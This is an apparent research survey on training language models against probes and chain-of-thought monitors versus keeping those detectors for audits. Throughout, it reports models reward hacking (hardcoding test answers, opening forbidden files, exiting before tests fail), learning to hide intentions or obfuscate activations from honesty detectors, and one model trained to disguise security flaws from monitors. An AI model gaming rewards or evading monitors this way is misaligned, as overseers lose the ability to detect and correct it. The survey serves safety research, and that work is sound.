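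Text-based judges can also fail. When the judge Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, the model learned to cheat in most runs. The share of cheating programs with an explanation after the code rose to 29%, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. Whether a program had such an explanation was only weakly related to the judge's errors, so the explanations can't account for most of the failure. In the three runs examined more closely, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Adding another text-based judge may therefore provide less protection than its accuracy before training suggests. A more capable judge helped, and the model trained with it solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7%.

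Monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made errors at random did at least as well as the general probe and the judge. Random errors give the model no pattern to exploit, so a developer choosing between a probe and a judge needs to know which errors each one makes as well as how many.

### When activations add to the text

A small experiment from July 2026 illustrates that a probe can add little when a fault is visible. The experimenter trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic such as 25 − 12 − 18 and planted a bug in the grader that made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The model did not find this loophole by itself, so the experimenter used longer calculations, printed the wrong but accepted number in the prompt and showed an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time, and its true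 accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

A linear probe separated cheating answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the printed number was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, the probe did little better than guessing, so it could not have given an early warning either.

The experimenter also tried to produce harder-to-see cheating by requiring several lines of working. The model instead learned to do the arithmetic honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This was one tiny model with a single run per setup, so the result does not show that disguised cheating is rare. It suggests that disguised cheating may be hard to study this way, because GRPO can reinforce a disguised cheat only if the model produces one.

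Fel and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking had much better results but has a similar limitation. Their 9-billion-parameter model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and it could read the target from a file that the instructions told it not to open. Ordinary training raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100%. Subtracting a score based on the model's internal states from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file.

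The score worked whether it came from the policy or from a separate, unchanged model. On the policy's activations, the original probe's balanced accuracy (which weights honest and prohibited actions equally) fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90 when the score entered training only through the reward, and to 0.57 when gradients also passed through the score. Refitting the probe restored its balanced accuracy to between 0.97 and 0.98 in every case.

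However, the record of the model's actions shows whether it opened the file. Fel and colleagues used this record to drop the offending attempts, which worked in only one of three runs, but they did not try using it to penalize those attempts. *Steering RL Training* found that penalizing attempts was more effective than dropping them even with exact labels, so the probe penalty's advantage may have come from the penalty and not from the activations.

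*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) compares the two sources of information more directly by testing sycophancy probes on four reasoning models against a classifier based on word frequencies. The probe was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but less accurate on a Falcon model. On two Qwen models, it did better only in cases where the model was most strongly committed to agreeing. Word frequencies are a weak baseline, and a capable language model reading the same text might match the probe on Llama.

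Whether activations can add information beyond the text depends partly on which model they come from. If they come from a frozen copy, the probe's score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a sufficiently good reader could in principle work it out from the text, although the probe may need less compute.

A live detector can also respond to differences the text doesn't show. For example, it might distinguish an assistant that believes smoking strengthens the gums from one that gives the same answer to please the patient. Asking each assistant the question without the patient's suggestion might also reveal the difference, and doesn't require access to activations.

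An internal signal therefore adds information when the text does not reveal the fault but the activations do. OLMo's preference data shows that both conditions matter, because neither the judge nor the probe could find the source of the sycophancy in individual answers. Before using a probe as a reward, developers should compare it with a strong text-based judge on the same answers, including answers with faults that the judge misses.

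## How a model can appear honest to the detector

Developers who train a model with an honesty detector want a lower dishonesty score to mean that the model lies less. But training against a detector can also lead the model to conceal its lies, as Cundy and Gleave found, and a low score can be misleading even without concealment. The model may learn wording that the detector misclassifies. Its activations may change until the detector's rule no longer fits them. It may come to represent a rewarded falsehood as true. Or the detector may have tracked something that only correlated with honesty in its training data.

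The table shows whether each change can make a false or dishonest answer look better to the detector during training.

| What changes | Gradient through a live probe | Live detector in the reward | Frozen copy in the reward | Preference labels fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording misleads the detector | Not directly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the pairs contain such wording |
| Activations move away from the probe | Yes, directly | Yes, as a side effect | No | No |
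| The model believes the falsehood | Yes | Yes, as a side effect | No | No |
| The model matches a correlate of honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Misleading wording

A detector learns from a limited set of lies. If most of them are flat denials, it may give a low deception score to a vague statement that leaves the same false impression. A policy can learn to make such statements under any training method that lets it choose its words, whichever model's activations the detector reads. A penalty in the loss doesn't directly allow this, because it acts only on existing text. With fixed preference labels, the policy can learn this only if the pairs already contain some misleadingly worded lies, although a reward model fitted to the labels can extend the pattern to new wording.

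Even when people can read how a model's wording has changed, it is hard to tell whether the model has become more honest. Suppose a model stops writing "auditors have confirmed these figures" and starts writing "company reports describe these figures as reliable". The new sentence is more honest if the model only has information about what the company reports contain, but it is a more effective lie if the model has information that the figures are wrong.

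Adding vague lies and misleading omissions to the detector's training data helps it catch the kinds that developers have thought of. A strong KL penalty discourages unusual phrasing, but does little to prevent misleading phrases that the reference model already uses often.

### Activations that move

A live detector applies a fixed rule to the activations of the model being trained. Training keeps changing those activations, so the rule can become inaccurate. This can happen because a gradient through the probe pushes the activations or because they drift for other reasons, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. Running the detector on a frozen copy of the model avoids this problem, but it then can't detect a new intention behind familiar words.

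Shifting the activations along the probe's direction can also change the model's beliefs if later layers use that direction to compute whether a claim is true.

### A falsehood that the model comes to believe

Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for telling customers that a product passed a safety test it failed. At first the chatbot represents the claim as false, and a live detector flags it. If training then leads the chatbot to believe the claim, the detector's score falls. That is correct by the definition of honesty, because the chatbot now says what it believes, but customers still receive the same false claim.

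Models can acquire false beliefs this deep. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 model-written documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One version learned that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and applied this in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. When the falsehoods were plausible, the models often held their position through four rounds of debate against another model and, according to linear probes, represented the claims much as they represented genuine knowledge. Claims that contradict basic knowledge held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. The model's internal representation of the law also differed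 from that of real knowledge.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one 8-billion-parameter model to believe any claim inside a special tag in its prompt. To detect disbelief, they used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they point towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly when the tag held a false claim than when there was no claim. After training on documents about thousands of invented facts, the model showed no stronger sign of disbelief for new false claims than for true ones, so a detector that relied on this signal would not have flagged them.

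The drop in the signal does not prove that the model fully believes its claims. Under pressure, it abandoned them more readily than models that had each been taught one specific fact. Sutradhar and Roger had also fitted the lens to the original model, so some of the drop could have occurred because training shifted the activations. They later rewarded the model for acting on a claim without naming the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. This raised its apparent belief on several tests, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes that measure harder to trust.

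Training a model on thousands of documents that state a falsehood probably teaches it much more thoroughly than rewarding the model for stating it would. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) describe an experiment that is closer to ordinary training. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer a blogger's gender from a post and commit to an answer, and it was wrong on 29% of 400 posts. They then trained models on either the correct answers or the wrong ones and tested them on unrelated questions, including 90 on topics that the Chinese government censors. The two kinds of training had nearly identical effects. They suggest that training on false answers may teach a model only a wrong link between question and answer, much as it might absorb a wrong fact.

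A harder test used 34 answers selected because they were persuasive but wrong. A probe that read the activations before the model began to reason recovered the blogger's true gender in 74% of these cases, so the model often had information that contradicted its answer. Training on these answers led to slightly more dishonesty on the censorship questions but had no effect on the MASK benchmark. The sample is small, and the probe was trained on the bloggers' true genders, so it may have relied on information that the model itself did not use. But if the interpretation is right, rewarding false answers could produce a model that makes errors without intending to deceive, and a probe for intent would have nothing to detect.

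A frozen copy of the model from before training offers some protection, because it can still flag a falsehood that the policy now represents as true. Developers can also test the trained policy on facts they have verified. Both checks work only where the frozen copy or the developers already had the right answer. The frozen copy can also wrongly penalize the policy for stating something true that the policy learned during training.

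### A detector that tracks something else

Sometimes the score can mislead without any change in the model, because the detector never measured honesty. This can happen with every training method in the table.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports a simple case from robotics. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. The experiment used Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. A sparse autoencoder broke the model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked the task and its current phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then had the system compare several possible sequences of movements and choose the one whose features scored highest.

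The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed its task in only one of four test episodes. Choosing sequences at random, or by randomly selected features, also gave one success in four. The original policy succeeded in all four episodes, and the researchers' sampling procedure without the feature score succeeded in three.

This experiment involved no training, so the robot model could not have learned to manipulate the features. The features were interpretable and easy to optimize, but they did not identify movements that would work. With only four episodes, the difference between one success and three could easily be due to chance, so the result is stronger evidence that the score can rise without any benefit than that using it did harm. The result also limits what one can conclude from Yeung and Ramaswamy's arithmetic probe, which improved accuracy when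 used to select among finished answers. Selection without training is safer than using a detector as a reward, but it still requires a detector that tracks the intended property.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in truth detectors. The researchers tested methods that use no labels, such as CCS, and a probe trained on labeled number comparisons, an easy task that people can check. One dataset contained statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Although the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. In another test, the researchers paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each arithmetic problem, then randomly chose one to receive extra punctuation, a different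 tense or the approval of a character in the prompt. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was the most prominent one.

A third dataset mixed arithmetic with questions of political opinion, which have no agreed answer. Many methods assigned at least as much confidence to their classifications of the opinion questions as to those of the arithmetic, and one classified every politically liberal answer as correct. Using that method to reward truthfulness would train a model to express liberal opinions with confidence.

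Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably. The first combines several detectors in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. It avoided the political confusion in the PolitiFact data, but a similar confusion remained in classifying uncivil comments on news sites. The second, which sometimes helped, adds labels from easy questions to an unsupervised method so that the labels rule out irrelevant features.

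Better labels can remove a correlate that developers know about. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by training their probe on cases where following instructions meant giving a false answer. An unknown correlate is a bigger problem, because where people can't check the answers, they have no labels that would expose the mistake. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work, warns that the failure may go unnoticed until it has serious consequences.

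### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can keep one detector out of training and run it only on the finished model. If the training detector classifies the model as honest and the held-out detector does not, the developer has reason to distrust the result.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* compared several such checks on a one-billion-parameter model. It used probes to label preference pairs in one set of runs and added the probe's score to the loss in another. The table shows the AUROC of three groups of toxic-language probes after training.

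| Training method | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Probes fitted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs labeled by a text classifier | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs labeled by one probe | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs labeled by ten probes | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, probe penalty in the loss | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

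Toxicity stayed readable in every run that used a probe, whether the probe supplied labels or was part of the loss. Readability dropped most with the text classifier, which does not use activations. The study suggests that labels from a probe encourage the model to preserve the features the probe reads. That explanation is doubtful, because the model receives only the labels, whether they come from a probe or a text classifier. Each method had a single run, so the difference may be noise.

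The loss penalty was also a weak test because it lowered the share of toxic answers only from 38% to 35%, compared with 22% before fine-tuning. The held-out probes were the same type as the training probes and were trained on different samples of the same data, so they could be used to detect that the model had evaded one particular probe, but not that all the probes shared a mistake.

A held-out detector is more informative if it works differently from the one used in training. Nanda points out that where linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He says he does not know whether training against a probe would damage these other tools too.

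Even a very different detector has blind spots. An honesty detector should not flag a falsehood that the model sincerely believes, so catching those errors requires a test of accuracy. A detector also becomes a weaker check when it is used repeatedly. If a held-out detector misses 10% of dishonest models, and developers keep training new models until one passes, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten dishonest models will pass.

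### Retraining the detector

Developers could also refit the probe regularly during training so that it keeps up with changes in the model's activations. Nanda thinks this would probably make the training more effective, but it worries him more than applying a fixed probe to the current model's activations. A model trained against a fixed probe may learn to avoid only that probe, and developers can probably fit a new one afterward. If they refit the probe every 100 steps, the model may end up with representations that no probe can easily read.

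Suppose three directions in the activations distinguish lies from honest answers. Training against a fixed probe that reads one of them puts no direct pressure on the other two. If developers refit the probe whenever it stops working, training acts on each direction in turn, until no linear probe can separate the two kinds of answer. The model may then have stopped lying, or its lies may produce the same kind of activations as its honest answers, and developers can't use a linear probe to find out which has happened.

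Training against a probe can have three outcomes. The model may change as intended, its representations may shift in a way that a refitted probe can still read, or they may shift so that no refitted probe can read them. A commenter on Nanda's post objects that Nanda accepts the risk of the third outcome once but refuses the same risk later. The commenter asks why the third outcome, if unlikely at first, should become more likely after the second outcome has occurred. The representations may well shift again, but perhaps still in a way that a refitted probe can read.

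Nanda replies that repeated refitting will eventually destroy the ability to probe the model, because it puts much more pressure on the model to make the property undetectable by any probe. The total risk would grow even if the risk per refit stayed constant. If each refit carried an independent 2% risk of the worst outcome, 50 refits (one every 100 steps for 5,000 steps) would carry a 64% risk. The risk would stop growing if the model became honest early, since it would have no lies left to hide. In the toxicity experiments and in Fel and colleagues' work, probes that researchers refitted after training worked well. This supports Nanda's expectation about unchanging probes but does not settle what refitting during training would do.

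The commenter favors going further by updating the probe constantly and letting the gradient pass through the calculation that builds it. If the model rotated its activations, the examples used to build the probe would rotate too, and the new probe would turn with them, so the rotation would not lower the score. The commenter is less sure that this would prevent the model from encoding the difference in a nonlinear form that a linear probe could not read.

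### Separating beliefs from desires

Retraining the detector is meant to keep up with the activations as they change. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) instead considers a system in which the reward cannot directly change them. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees with critics that rewarding current language models for their internal states is almost certainly a very bad idea. He makes an exception for interpretability tools thorough enough to detect any bad thought, but he thinks such tools are unlikely.

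Byrnes takes human compassion as his model for an alternative. People can feel bad when they see a friend suffer, but also when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering. He infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activity within a person's learned picture of the world. In his terms, the brain already uses a kind of interpretability in training. Yet people don't usually escape the bad feeling by losing the knowledge that their friend is suffering.

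He explains this by a separation between beliefs and desires. People can expect things they don't want and want things they don't expect, and he holds that the brain stores the two in different places and updates them differently. Beliefs change when predictions fail. Desires change in response to reward. In his simplified model, a thought or plan is a pattern of activity b on the belief side, and desires give it a value

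V = w·b,

where a positive value means that the plan seems good. Reward changes the weights w, but it does not directly change how the system forms b. A detector of deception could read b and lower the reward for deceptive plans. The system would come to want those plans less, while the reward would create no gradient that made the plans harder to detect.

In an invented example, training subtracts twice the detector's deception score from the reward. An honest plan earns 0.5 and has a score of 0. Plan A is deceptive and earns 1, but its score of 0.9 reduces the reward to −0.8. If the system considers only these two plans, it learns to prefer the honest one. Plan B is also deceptive and earns 1, but its score is only 0.1. Its reward after the penalty is 0.8, which is more than the honest plan's 0.5.

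Byrnes originally wrote that his arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the detector, but on 13 February 2026 he added a correction describing a pair of plans like these. Nothing pushes the belief side to invent plan B, but if plan B comes up by chance, the reward makes the system more likely to repeat it. A partly evasive plan that gets slightly more reward could also lead to plan B step by step. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, because the reward cannot directly rewrite what the system has learned about the world.

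The separation would therefore help most with two of the failures in the table, activations that move and falsehoods that become beliefs. It would not fix a detector that tracks a correlate or misreads a deceptive plan. Byrnes also expects indirect effects, and says that human social instincts are less reliable than they might seem in theory. For example, he suggests, as his own interpretation, that some autistic adults find innate reactions to eye contact overwhelming and have learned since childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid those reactions. On this account, they understand that another person is angry, but the knowledge doesn't trigger the reaction. In the proposal's terms, the belief remains accurate but the detector no longer responds to it.

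Commenters questioned the analogy. One suggested that the brain's method may be robust because an accurate picture of other people's feelings is useful for many purposes. Byrnes replied that this usefulness would keep the picture accurate but would not keep it connected to the reward. Another commenter could imagine such a mechanism for spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but doubted that brains have one for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

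Current language models have no comparable division. The weights trained to predict text also determine which answer the model gives, and reinforcement learning changes them. An update that makes an answer more likely can also alter the activations that a live detector reads.

One commenter suggested creating a division with gradient routing, a technique that limits which of a model's parameters a given training signal can change. Gradients from the detector-based reward would reach only the parameters responsible for desires:

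change in parameters = learning rate × m × gradient,

where m is 1 for those parameters and 0 for all others. The commenter acknowledged that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable. It is also unclear whether developers would have to build the division in from the start of training or could find it in a finished model. And the reward might still work against the detector by a less direct path.

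A crude form of routing is to restrict further training to the layers after the one the probe reads. If the probe reads layer 20, the activations at that layer then stay the same for any given text, so a live detector gives the same scores as a frozen copy. The model can still learn misleading wording, and there is no guarantee that its beliefs are represented before layer 20 and its desires after it.

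### How robust the detector has to be

None of these safeguards makes a detector impossible to fool, but by Nanda's argument about the easiest path, that may not be necessary. If the model can also do well by being honest, the detector only needs to be robust enough to outweigh whatever disfavors honesty. Nanda says this "seems to somewhat work" in his own research on altering activations during training. He expects such methods to be most useful for steering what a model generalizes from its training, for example away from reward hacking.

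Whether the condition holds depends on the task as well as the detector. A model that can solve a programming problem loses little by solving it honestly, so a modest detector may be enough. A model that can't solve it may get no reward for admitting failure and full reward for faking success. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that fewer unmonitored runs learned to cheat when the problems were easier.

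The condition also assumes that the detector favors honesty. If it instead tracks something that only correlates with honesty, making it more robust only trains the model more reliably toward the wrong target. If the detector does distinguish honesty from its correlates, developers can reduce the pressure by rewarding honest answers more. In the earlier example of the subtle lie, the penalty weight λ had to exceed 4 before the honest answer received the higher total reward. If the grader gave the honest answer 0.9 instead of 0.6, λ would only have to exceed 1.

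## Whether to train on internals or reserve them for audits

Even a detector that works as a reward may be more useful to developers if they use it only to audit models after training. Karnofsky's more cautious proposal used internal states this way, and researchers disagree about whether developers should ever train on them.

### The case for training only on outputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated the main objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." When developers optimize against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", he argued, they partly encourage better thoughts and partly encourage bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

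In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz proposes as a rule that developers should train an AI system only on its outputs, not on what they learn by examining how it produces them. He says they need those examinations to detect when the system is misbehaving.

The argument has three premises:

1. Outputs don't always reveal misbehavior, so developers need a tool that examines how the model produced them.
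2. Training a model to score well with that tool makes the tool worse at finding whatever misbehavior remains.
3. Losing the tool does more harm than the training does good, and no other tool can replace it.

Few people in this debate dispute the need for such a tool. The other two premises are empirical. Almost by definition, the lies left after successful training against a detector are mostly ones it misses, but we can't infer from this how many are left.

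Suppose a model lies in 1,000 of 10,000 answers and a detector flags 900 of those lies. After training, the detector flags nothing. The model might now tell 50 undetected lies or 900. Either way, the detector no longer works as a check, but training has removed most of the lies in the first case and few in the second. Developers would need a different detector or a set of verified answers to know which had happened.

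Zvi also applies the rule to indirect pressure. Suppose developers use a monitor to find training tasks on which the model cheats, then fix those tasks. The tasks that still allow cheating are the ones where the monitor detected no cheating, so the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. He thinks any use of the monitor's findings that affects a model adds some of this pressure. Taken strictly, this would also count against audits, because a company that changes its training after a failed audit is using the audit's findings too. The practical question is how much pressure a tool can withstand before it stops being useful.

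### Discarding a model or training it to pass

The April 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes Matt MacDermott's example of how much the two uses of a detector can differ. Suppose 90% of a company's ideas for training produce misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the company discards every model that fails and tries another idea, it will need between five and six attempts on average, and the model it keeps will have a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company instead trains each model to pass, and a misaligned model can easily learn to do so, the chance falls to about 10%.

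That last figure assumes that the training never makes a misaligned model aligned. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests a more general comparison. Let c be the probability that a new model is misaligned and caught, and m the probability that it is misaligned and missed. A company that discards every model it catches ends up with a misaligned one with probability

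m / (1 − c).

Training on internals is the better choice only if it leaves the company with a misaligned model less often than this. In MacDermott's example, c is 0.81 and m is 0.09, which gives about 47%. (The formula ignores the aligned models that fail the test, so the result is slightly below 50%.) Training on internals would therefore have to succeed more than half the time. The post objects that a real model is not simply aligned or misaligned, but behaves well in some situations and badly in others. It raises the question of how training changes that mixture.

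Discarding a model is also expensive, and a company that has spent heavily on training one will want to repair it instead. Another commenter on the same post describes a way to repair a model without rewarding a low score. During training, developers would track a measure of reward hacking based on the model's internals and stop when it rises. They would find the tasks responsible, fix them and any others with the same flaw, and restart from a point before the problem began. The commenter concedes that a hidden form of cheating could survive by chance, but training would never have rewarded the model for hiding it.

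*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes another kind of repair. When a judge finds misbehavior, it would describe the fault in general terms and derive a principle, which developers would then train the model to follow. The post suggests, without experimental evidence, that this is less likely to produce hidden misbehavior than a simple penalty. It favors training against reward hacking and careless work, but says that developers who catch a model scheming against them should probably not deploy it.

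### Why some researchers want to train on internals

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda objects that Zvi's rule holds internals to a stricter standard than outputs. All training rewards some measurable stand-in for the behavior developers want, and a model can exploit any such stand-in. By convention, developers train on a model's behavior, avoid training on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and mostly ignore its activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for this convention.

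The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports part of his argument, since training on human approval alone taught their model to mislead people. But one can also meet the demand for consistency by rejecting both kinds of training. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the researcher John Wentworth thinks RLHF is terrible because it rewards bad behavior that looks good. He would prefer to understand a model's concepts well enough to write the intended goal into it directly. The post calls this intractable. It expresses more optimism about training on imperfect measures, on the grounds that current models seem fairly well aligned apart from faults such as reward hacking.

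Nanda also questions how much an audit based on internals is worth. "We don't have lie detectors that I trust," he writes, and he thinks the only important use of internals so far has been in probes that detect misuse. If the tools are not yet good enough for audits, developers would lose less by training on them, but the case for using them as rewards is also weaker. A detector may be good enough for an audit before it is good enough for training, because people can investigate an audit's false alarms before acting on them, whereas a reward applies to thousands of answers without anyone checking.

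Nanda guesses that using internals to improve a model's skills would damage audits much less than using them to make the model safe. He would not worry much if a company used them to teach a model to write tidier code or adapt to a user's language and culture. Using them to prevent reward hacking is a harder case because it might interfere with detecting deception in general.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* goes further and predicts that alignment will depend on training with interpretability. It mainly argues that training on outputs controls what a model does but not why. A capable model with bad aims would have a reason to produce the outputs its developers reward, so good outputs are weak evidence of good aims. Developers could in principle edit the aims directly, but the post argues that finding a direction that signals reward hacking is much easier than rewiring the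 network. The remaining option is to train the model, using that direction as a detector to guide the training.

The post accepts Yudkowsky's claim that such training encourages both better behavior and better concealment. But it points out that the claim leaves open how much of each to expect, and that some methods may greatly reduce misbehavior with little loss of interpretability. It also says its argument probably fails for a superintelligent system that reasons about how to defeat the detector. This is a large concession, since Yudkowsky was mainly worried about very capable systems. The remaining disagreement, about less capable models, is narrower and easier to test.

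### Goodfire's program

Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations is an early part of a larger program at Goodfire. The company's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the goal of controlling what a model learns from each training example, which the company calls intentional design.

In the essay's main illustration, a model trains on text that solves simple mathematics problems in the style of a pirate. It gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire uses the features found by a sparse autoencoder. Each feature k receives the score

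average over tokens t of aₖ(t) × [dₖ · g(t)],

where aₖ(t) is how active the feature is at that token, dₖ is its direction in the activations, and g(t) is the gradient that training sends to the activations. The scores estimate how strongly the example affects each feature. Developers could then keep the changes related to mathematics and reject the ones related to pirates. In a more ambitious version, a language model with a written set of principles would make this choice for every example.

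Simply deleting the pirate part of the gradient does not work, because the model learns the style another way. Goodfire says it has methods that prevented this in its experiments. It calls the general principle "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients). Critics reply that developers understand only some of the features, so the model can still learn an unwanted lesson if that lesson also affects features nobody has identified.

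A simpler method uses internals only to choose the training data. On its web page *Large Language Models*, Goodfire reports that probes traced a harmful behavior to particular training examples, and that removing those examples reduced the behavior by 63% without hurting performance. This method doesn't reward the model for its activations, but it would still break Zvi's rule because the probe's findings affect training. If the company later used the same probe in an audit, the probe would be less likely to find the harmful examples it had already missed.

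In its essay, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and another in audits. Training tools run constantly, so they must use little compute, while an audit of a finished model can be slow and thorough. Goodfire proposes sparse autoencoders for training, and activation oracles or AI agents that investigate models for audits. It acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so several might fail at once on a model that violates it. Goodfire also describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading company's main models.

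Part of the dispute is about Goodfire's business. A commenter under Nanda's post says the real criticism is that Goodfire plans to sell leading AI companies help with training on internals, which would use up the tools that others want to keep for audits. The commenter can't see how else investors would expect more than $1.2 billion in future profits. Nanda doubts that this is the plan. He argues that there are only about five possible customers and that each could repeat the research itself for less than about $25 million. He thinks companies adapting open models would be a better market. Goodfire says it works with companies training foundation models "to interpret their models", which fits either account.

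### Who has to show what

In a reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen argues that the important difference between training on outputs and training on internals is whether developers can still check the result. If they train on behavior, they can check the chain of thought, which comes earlier in the process that produces the behavior. If they also train on the chain of thought, they can still check the activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, they have nothing earlier to check, and the model may have learned to hide its faults in the activations.

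Nanda answers that other tools may still work when a linear probe fails, but this helps only if they fail for different reasons than the probe does. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends checking how closely the failures of the training and audit detectors are related, not only whether developers used a particular detector in training.

Schoen also worries about who has to provide the evidence. He expects companies to adopt any method that improves their models unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. If a penalty based on internals appeared to solve reward hacking, he thinks companies would use it even without a held-out detector they trusted. He wants developers instead to show that a method is safe before they use it.

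Nanda replies that other researchers could easily test whether a method leads to concealment, and that doing so is a high priority. But he adds that critics who found concealment would also have to show either that the method fails to improve the model's behavior or that the tool it breaks is important. This puts critics in a difficult position, because Nanda also says that nobody has yet shown internals to be important for much. A company could therefore damage a future audit tool before anyone could show that it was useful.

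*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both sides. Its models could earn rewards on programming tasks by hardcoding the answers that the tests expected. The researchers penalized this using deception probes trained on unrelated data. Some models learned to justify the hardcoding in words that the probes classified as honest. In others, the activations shifted until the probes no longer flagged the deception. But when the KL penalty and the probe penalty were both strong enough, the models solved the tasks honestly. Cundy and Gleave had also found that a strong KL penalty could prevent evasion.

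The activations also shifted when no probe affected the reward, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles. In one environment, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Even general probes fitted after training showed this drop, although a new probe trained on examples of this particular trick detected it perfectly. Keeping a probe out of training therefore does not ensure it will work in an audit.

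### Training on internals at the end

Some researchers would allow training on internals only at certain times. Under one proposal, it would happen only after all capability training has finished. Alternating between the two is dangerous, on this view, because capability training creates new faults, training on internals removes only those the detector can find, and further capability training builds on the rest. A single final round would remove the detectable faults, and no later capability training would build on the hidden ones. The company would run its safety tests on the version from before this round, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both available.

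This would protect the audit, since nobody would have trained the earlier version against the detector. But even a single round of reinforcement learning contains many updates, and each can favor lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave's models learned to evade their detector within one training run. Testing the earlier version would also miss any fault that the final round introduced. The company would have to be willing to withdraw both versions if the earlier one failed, which is doubtful even according to the proposal.

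A different reason to wait, from a commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, is that any held-out test gradually loses its value, so developers might as well train on it once it has little left to reveal. The post itself favors training on internals near the beginning, because good aims that a model acquires early may persist and a less capable model is less able to defeat the detector. No experiment has compared the two schedules.

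### Chain of thought as a precedent

Developers have more experience of this problem with chains of thought. Reasoning models often write out their plans in ordinary language, so people or other models can check them for signs of cheating. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) explains that current models can't reason through long sequences of steps without writing them down. The Forum, an industry body, therefore expects chain-of-thought monitoring to work best against harms that require complex reasoning.

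*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) tested what happens when developers train against such a monitor. The models worked on programming tasks and sometimes cheated, for example by making a program exit before its tests could fail. As Zvi recounts, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught much more of this than one that saw only the model's actions. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward, the model at first became more capable without cheating more. With further training, it learned to leave its intentions out of the chain of thought and continued to cheat. The paper recommends against strong training pressure on chains of thought.

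The experiment may have made concealment unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites a comment by Josh Levy, who notes that the monitor in these training runs could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. The model could cheat openly in the code as long as it kept its plan out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues designed the monitor this way to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning.

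The same post describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security flaws in code. When a monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When a monitor saw the reasoning too, the model used that reasoning to make the flaw look harmless to the monitor. Against both monitors together, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed undetected. This suggests that combining different monitors can make evasion much harder than using any one alone. But a developer who uses every monitor in the reward has none left for the audit.

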